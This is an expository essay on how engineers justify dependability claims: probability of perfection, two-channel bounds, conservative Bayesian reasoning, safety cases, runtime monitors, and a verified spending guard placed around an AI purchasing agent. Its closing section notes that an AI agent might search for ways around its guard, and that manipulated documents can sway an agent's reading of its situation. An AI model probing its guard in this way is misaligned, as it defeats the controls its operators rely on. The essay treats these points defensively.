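Tests can establish more modest claims. Engineers use the word "demand" for an occasion when a safety system has to act. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99 per cent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This holds only if the test demands are as varied as those in real use and the testers recognise every failure.

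### The probability of perfection

A proof can give good reason to believe that a program never fails, but it gives little reason to believe that the program fails at a particular rate, such as once in ten million hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls a component perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long people use it. Nobody can be certain that a component is perfect, but engineers can estimate the probability that it is.

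An accepted proof does not make the probability of perfection 1, because the specification may be wrong. For the purchasing agent's gate, the doubts about the four assumptions add up to 6.1 per cent. If a wrong quote from the bank counts as an imperfection of the gate, the gate's probability of perfection is at least 93.9 per cent.

A probability of perfection applies to any length of time. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90 per cent sure that it will survive them all, engineers could show that it fails on at most one demand in 100,000. A 90 per cent probability of perfection gives the same assurance, and would still do so over ten million demands.

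But the figure doesn't limit the damage in the other 10 per cent of cases. If an aircraft's software has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault, and the fault would cause a crash on one flight in 100, the aircraft isn't safe to fly. Engineers therefore also need some test evidence that an imperfect component would rarely fail.

The estimate has to come from experience with similar components. If a method has produced a perfect component in all *n* attempts so far, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes. But nobody can be sure that the ten earlier components were perfect, only that they have run for years without a known failure. Littlewood and Rushby find it credible that a thoroughly analysed component has between one chance in 100 and one in 10,000 of being imperfect,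 but they concede that nobody has experience in assessing such figures.

### Two channels

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. In an emergency, the reactor fails to shut down only if both fail.

Multiplying the two systems' failure rates gives the wrong rate of joint failure if some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the rest. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in a million demands, but the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

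Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a failure rate for the complex system and a probability of imperfection for the simple one. Let *a* be the chance that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *b* the chance that the simple system is imperfect. A perfect system never fails, so both can fail only if the simple one is imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails and simple system is imperfect)
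= P(complex system fails | simple system is imperfect) × *b*
= *a* × *b*.

The last step requires that learning of a fault in the simple system would not change the chance that the complex system fails on this particular demand. That is plausible when *a* and *b* are known, because perfection is a property of the whole system and doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so hard demands don't invalidate the calculation. The bound is also cautious because it assumes that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.

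In practice, nobody knows *a* and *b* exactly, and a reason to raise one estimate may also be a reason to raise the other. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the designers of both systems misunderstood what the reactor needs. If they did, the complex system fails on 10 per cent of demands and the simple one is certainly imperfect. If they didn't, neither ever fails. Then *a* averages 0.001 and *b* averages 0.01, and the product of these averages is one in 100,000. But the average of *a* × *b* is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1, or one in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

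Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* for causes that could affect both systems, such as a shared misunderstanding or a shared sensor, and assuming that the systems always fail if such a cause exists. The bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *a* × *b*.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *a* and 10⁻² for *b*, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better evidence reduced both *a* and *b* to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but *C* would keep the bound at about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear assessors recommend never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, however good the evidence looks.

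Another method needs no separate estimate of common causes. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that *a* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that *b* is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts add up to at most 15 per cent. The assessor can then be at least 85 per cent confident that both claims are true and that the product of *a* and *b* is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts." However, 15 per cent is a large doubt, and the rule doesn't limit the risk if either claim is false.

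Suppose the purchasing agent also has a second channel, another company's fraud-detection service, which checks each actual charge and can stop it but misses one overspending payment in 1,000. The service doesn't rely on the bank's quotes, and it also checks payments that bypass the gate, so the 5.1 per cent doubt about those two assumptions belongs in *b*. Both channels use the company's definition of "spend", so the 1 per cent doubt about that definition belongs in *C*. The chance that a payment over the limit gets through is then at most 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.051, or about 1.005 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for the gate alone. A perfect service would lower it only to 1 per cent.

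The Sizewell regulators used a similar argument informally. Bishop and colleagues recount that the plan originally required the software system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the simple system could support a stronger claim. The regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and extensive tests of the software later supported the one in 1,000 figure.

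A second channel can also act when it shouldn't, by shutting down a healthy reactor or blocking a legitimate payment. Either channel can do this alone, so adding a second usually increases false alarms.

### What failure-free operation adds

Engineers can combine a prior probability of perfection with a record of demands handled without failure. To apply Bayes' rule, they must say how likely each possible failure rate was before the tests, which few experts can do reliably. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only one or two probabilities and assume the worst about the rest.

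Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000 (0.05 per cent). Before any tests, the worst case consistent with this belief is a 1.05 per cent chance of failure on the next demand. After 50 demands without failure, it falls to 0.057 per cent. More successes bring it closer to 0.05 per cent but never below, because the worst case assigns the expert's full 99 per cent confidence to a failure rate of exactly 0.05 per cent. If the expert also gives a 90 per cent probability to the system never failing, the worst case after 1,000 successes is 0.0032 per cent, about a sixteenth of what it would be without that extra belief.

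Strigini and Povyakalo ask only for the probability of perfection and calculate how likely the system is to survive a further period. Suppose this probability is 0.9, and that an imperfect system fails on each demand with probability *q*. After *n* demands without failure, the chance of surviving *n* more is

[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)²ⁿ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)ⁿ].

The denominator is the chance of surviving the first *n* demands, and the numerator is the chance of surviving all 2*n*. Writing *x* for (1 − *q*)ⁿ and multiplying top and bottom by 10 gives

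(9 + *x*²) / (9 + *x*).

The worst case is the value of *x* between 0 and 1 that makes the chance of survival smallest. The slope is zero there, so 2*x*(9 + *x*) = 9 + *x*², or *x*² + 18*x* − 9 = 0. The solution is *x* = √90 − 9, about 0.487, which gives a chance of survival of 2*x*, or about 97.4 per cent.

So the most dangerous imperfect system is one that had about an even chance of passing the test. If *n* is 1,000, such a system fails about once in 1,400 demands. The test would almost certainly have caught a system that failed much more often, and one that failed much less often would probably survive the next 1,000 demands too.

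The calculation gives an imperfect system a single failure rate, though an expert might want to spread belief over many. Spreading belief can't make the result worse. If *x* is the chance of passing the test at a given failure rate, then the overall chance of passing is the average of *x*, and the chance of passing and then surviving *n* more demands is the average of *x*². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so a single rate gives the lowest chance of survival among all spreads with the same chance of passing.

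The same method works for other priors and other periods.

| Prior probability of perfection | Worst-case chance of surviving *n*/10 more demands | *n* more | 10*n* more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.75% | 99.28% |

If engineers assign no prior probability to the system being perfect, its worst-case chance of survival is zero however long its record, because nothing rules out a prior in which the system is certain to fail on almost every demand and its past successes were luck. If they assign a prior probability of 90 per cent to perfection, the chance of survival falls towards 90 per cent as the period gets longer, but never below it.

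A prior that looks cautious can be much too optimistic. Suppose an expert gives a system a 90 per cent probability of being perfect and, if it is imperfect, treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An imperfect system would then fail on half of all demands on average. Such a system would almost certainly fail a test of 1,000 demands, so passing the test leaves only one chance in 18,000 of a failure in the next 1,000. Under the worst prior with the same 90 per cent probability of perfection, the chance is one in 38.

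A single failure of the relevant kind reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength of the method, because engineers who find a design fault in a supposedly perfect product normally withdraw and repair it, creating a new product with a new prior.

### Safety cases and aviation rules

Someone still has to justify a prior of 90 per cent. Engineers usually do this in an assurance case, called a safety case when the subject is safety. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, describes an assurance case as a documented set of claims about a system, with supporting arguments and evidence. A proof can be part of the evidence, and a good case lists what the proof assumes. Part of the case for the purchasing agent might look like this.

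| Assumption | Evidence | Known doubt | When to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | Several checkers accept the proof, and an engineer has read it | Checkers can share faults | Someone reports a new soundness bug |
| The definition of "spend" is the intended one | It classifies past payments correctly | The company may start to pay in new ways | The company opens a credit account |
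| Every payment passes through the gate | A search found no stored card numbers | The search may have missed one | The agent gets access to another system |
| The bank reports amounts correctly | Past quotes match past charges | The records contain few foreign payments | The bank changes its fees |

Reviewers can challenge one row of such a table without redoing the proof. The table will still omit any assumption that its authors never thought of, and long, expensive safety analyses have turned out to be wrong. Bishop and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on doubt, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that the costly analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare are "so often wrong" that regulators and insurers have to decide how to treat them.

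Safety cases also tend to omit how confident anyone is in their claims. At Sizewell, nobody stated how confident the regulators had to be that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. British rules require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group that met after the licensing discussed adding a requirement that engineers be as confident as reasonably practicable in their risk estimates, but nobody had adopted the idea by 2011.

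Aviation has more detailed rules. The standard DO-178C sets objectives for developing and checking aircraft software, and sets more of them when a failure would be more serious. DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, allows developers to meet some of these objectives by formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. To do so, they must write the analysis in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and justify the claim that their method never reports a false property as true. They must also describe and justify every assumption of the analysis. If they analyse the source code, they must show that the result still applies to the compiled program. They must also still run some tests on the real hardware.

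DO-333 doesn't convert a proof into a failure rate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests treating the work such standards require as evidence that software has no faults. On this reading, regulators can use the resulting probability of perfection to judge whether the software is reliable enough. This would explain how developers can certify software for a target of one failure in a billion hours when nobody can test for that long. The theory is hard to check because, as the paper observes, software of this quality is not expected to fail at all, so researchers can't compare standards by counting failures.

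These rules were written for programs in which each part serves a stated requirement, but the weights of a neural network don't each serve one. A joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft, according to Tan. Tan also describes Bloomfield and Rushby's recommendation to put a strongly assured guard around components that engineers can't assure strongly, such as neural networks. The purchasing agent's gate is a guard of this kind.

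### Monitoring assumptions at run time

Evidence that the bank's quotes were accurate last year doesn't show that they are accurate today, so engineers can add a monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions still hold. If one doesn't, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that is safe under weaker assumptions. For the purchasing agent, the simpler controller could refuse all payments until a person investigates.

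*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the fact that every model of a physical system deviates from reality, and it presents a method for deriving runtime monitors from the verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives an extreme example of such a deviation. If a file contains a verified model of a bouncing ball, renaming the file "car" and repeating the proof would not make any car safer.

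Suppose a proof about a car assumes that hard braking reduces its speed by at least 6 metres per second every second. If the car brakes hard at 20 metres per second, its speed a tenth of a second later should be at most 19.4, according to the model. A sensor reading of 19.3 is consistent with the model, but a reading of 19.6 is not, so the monitor raises an alarm.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies these methods to safety rules for self-driving cars, explains why a passed check is enough. The original proof shows that every state the model can reach from a safe starting point is safe. If the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the current one, the proof covers the current state too. The monitor only has to put measurements into a formula, so nothing has to be proved while the car drives. The formula has its own proof that satisfying it implies safety. *Verified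 Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the approach to systems that sensors can observe only partly.

A monitor may detect a false assumption too late to prevent harm. At 20 metres per second, a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 33 metres to stop. On a wet road where it slows by only 4, it needs 50. If the car ahead stops suddenly 35 metres away, the monitor will detect that the brakes are weaker than assumed only once a crash is unavoidable. Similarly, a monitor that compares the bank's quotes with its charges can't stop a single $5,000 charge from breaking the limit, because it detects the charge only afterwards. Engineers can leave a safety margin, or look for earlier signs that an assumption may not hold, such as rain on the windscreen.

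Early signs that an assumption is failing usually give only a probability. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds. They then combine these estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies. Each monitor should be calibrated, so that an assumption given a 90 per cent probability holds about 90 per cent of the time. Overconfidence is worse for safety than underconfidence, so they measure it separately.

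Suppose a proof depends on good brakes and accurate sensors, and monitors estimate the chances of these at 95 and 90 per cent, respectively. Multiplying gives an 85.5 per cent chance that both assumptions hold. Averaging gives 92.5 per cent, which is too high, because the chance that both hold can't exceed the 90 per cent chance that the sensors are accurate. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the calibration error of both methods, but they prove a limit on overconfidence only for multiplication. These results hold if the assumptions are independent in a certain sense and a false assumption usually leads to a failure.

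Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on an underpowered car that has to climb out of a valley and on an underwater vehicle, both controlled by neural networks. The combined monitors predicted failures better than the individual ones. They also warn against proofs whose assumptions are too strict. If a proof assumes sensors with no noise, the monitor will almost always report that the proof doesn't apply.

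Choosing what to monitor can be harder than building the monitor. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. In Littlewood and Rushby's account, two computers were supposed to pump fuel between the tanks. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but a fault prevented that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both computers had failed, probably because the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check properties of the whole system, such as whether each engine has fuel, because the requirements for individual parts often contain mistakes.

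A more recent proposal would check proofs as well as measurements during operation. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) describes a hierarchy of components, each with rules about how it may change. A component votes for a proposed change only if the change obeys that component's rules, and the system makes a joint change only if every component involved votes for it. Gopinath proved in Lean that, under stated conditions, these local checks ensure that the whole system meets its specification. The next step would be to connect several copies of Lean to check proposed changes as they arise.

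Nobody has built that part yet, and Gopinath acknowledges that someone would have to prove that the software and its external effects match the model. For the purchasing agent, the system could require a proof that each payment keeps the total within $1,000, but the proof would still use the price that the bank quoted. The proposal is more useful when the rules change. Each version of a system would have its own assumptions, limits on what it may do, and a list of what it must remain able to do. The list prevents a system from satisfying its safety rules by refusing every task.

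### Frequent updates

Companies often update AI systems, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Tan notes that statistical guarantees depend on a fixed configuration. If a system handles 10,000 demands a week and its developer changes it every Monday, the record for any one version covers at most 10,000 demands.

Engineers can reuse old evidence if they have grounds to believe that an update did not make the system worse. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, study how to get cautious estimates from such claims. As a simple example, suppose the old version has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in the next 1,000 demands, and the engineers are 98 per cent sure that the new one is no more likely to fail. By the law of total probability, the new version's chance of failing is then at most 2.1 per cent. Most of that comes from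 doubt about the update, and a company has to accept such doubt each time it updates the system.

A proof about a small guard avoids much of this problem, because the developer can replace the AI system without changing the guard. The guard's past successes become weaker evidence, since a new AI system may make different requests, but the guard's probability of perfection stays the same as long as the proof covers every request the new system could make.

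The safety case needs updating even if the guard stays the same. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recommends tracking each assumption so that people learn when it becomes invalid. Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", in effect the time a failed assumption takes to affect the claims that depend on it. If the bank changes its fees on Monday and the company doesn't compare quotes with charges until Friday, an agent that makes 50 payments a day will make about 200 based on a false assumption.

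### Attackers

Attackers weaken statistical evidence more than updates do. A fault that affects one request in a billion hardly matters in ordinary use, and testers will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. The faults that cause an error once in 5,000 years are harmless to most users because they are so rare, and their rarity also makes them attractive to attackers.

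In the two-channel calculation, an attacker who knows a weakness of the complex system can choose demands on which it always fails. This raises *a* to 1 and the bound from *C* + *a* × *b* to *C* + *b*. With Littlewood and Rushby's figures, the bound rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1 per cent. A record of *n* ordinary demands doesn't help against such an attacker, so the worst-case chance of survival falls from 97.4 per cent to the prior probability of perfection, 90 per cent.

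Of these figures, only the probability of perfection can remain valid when someone attacks the component, because a perfect component has no flaws to exploit. But it must be the probability that the component withstands everything an attacker could do, which is lower than the probability that it works in ordinary use. An engineer estimating it for a program before 2014 would have had no reason to consider Rowhammer. An AI agent that searches for ways around its guard raises the same difficulty, even if nobody told it to attack anything.

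Monitors also rely on measurements that an attacker may be able to falsify. An attacker who controls the car's speed sensor can make it report exactly what the model predicts while the brakes fail. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate their monitors for situations drawn from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can look for situations that were rare in it. Dykstra warns that anyone who can influence the documents an AI agent reads may also influence how the agent interprets its situation, so asking the agent whether its assumptions still hold is a poor check. The purchasing company would do better to get its account balance directly from the bank, over a connection that the agent can't reach.
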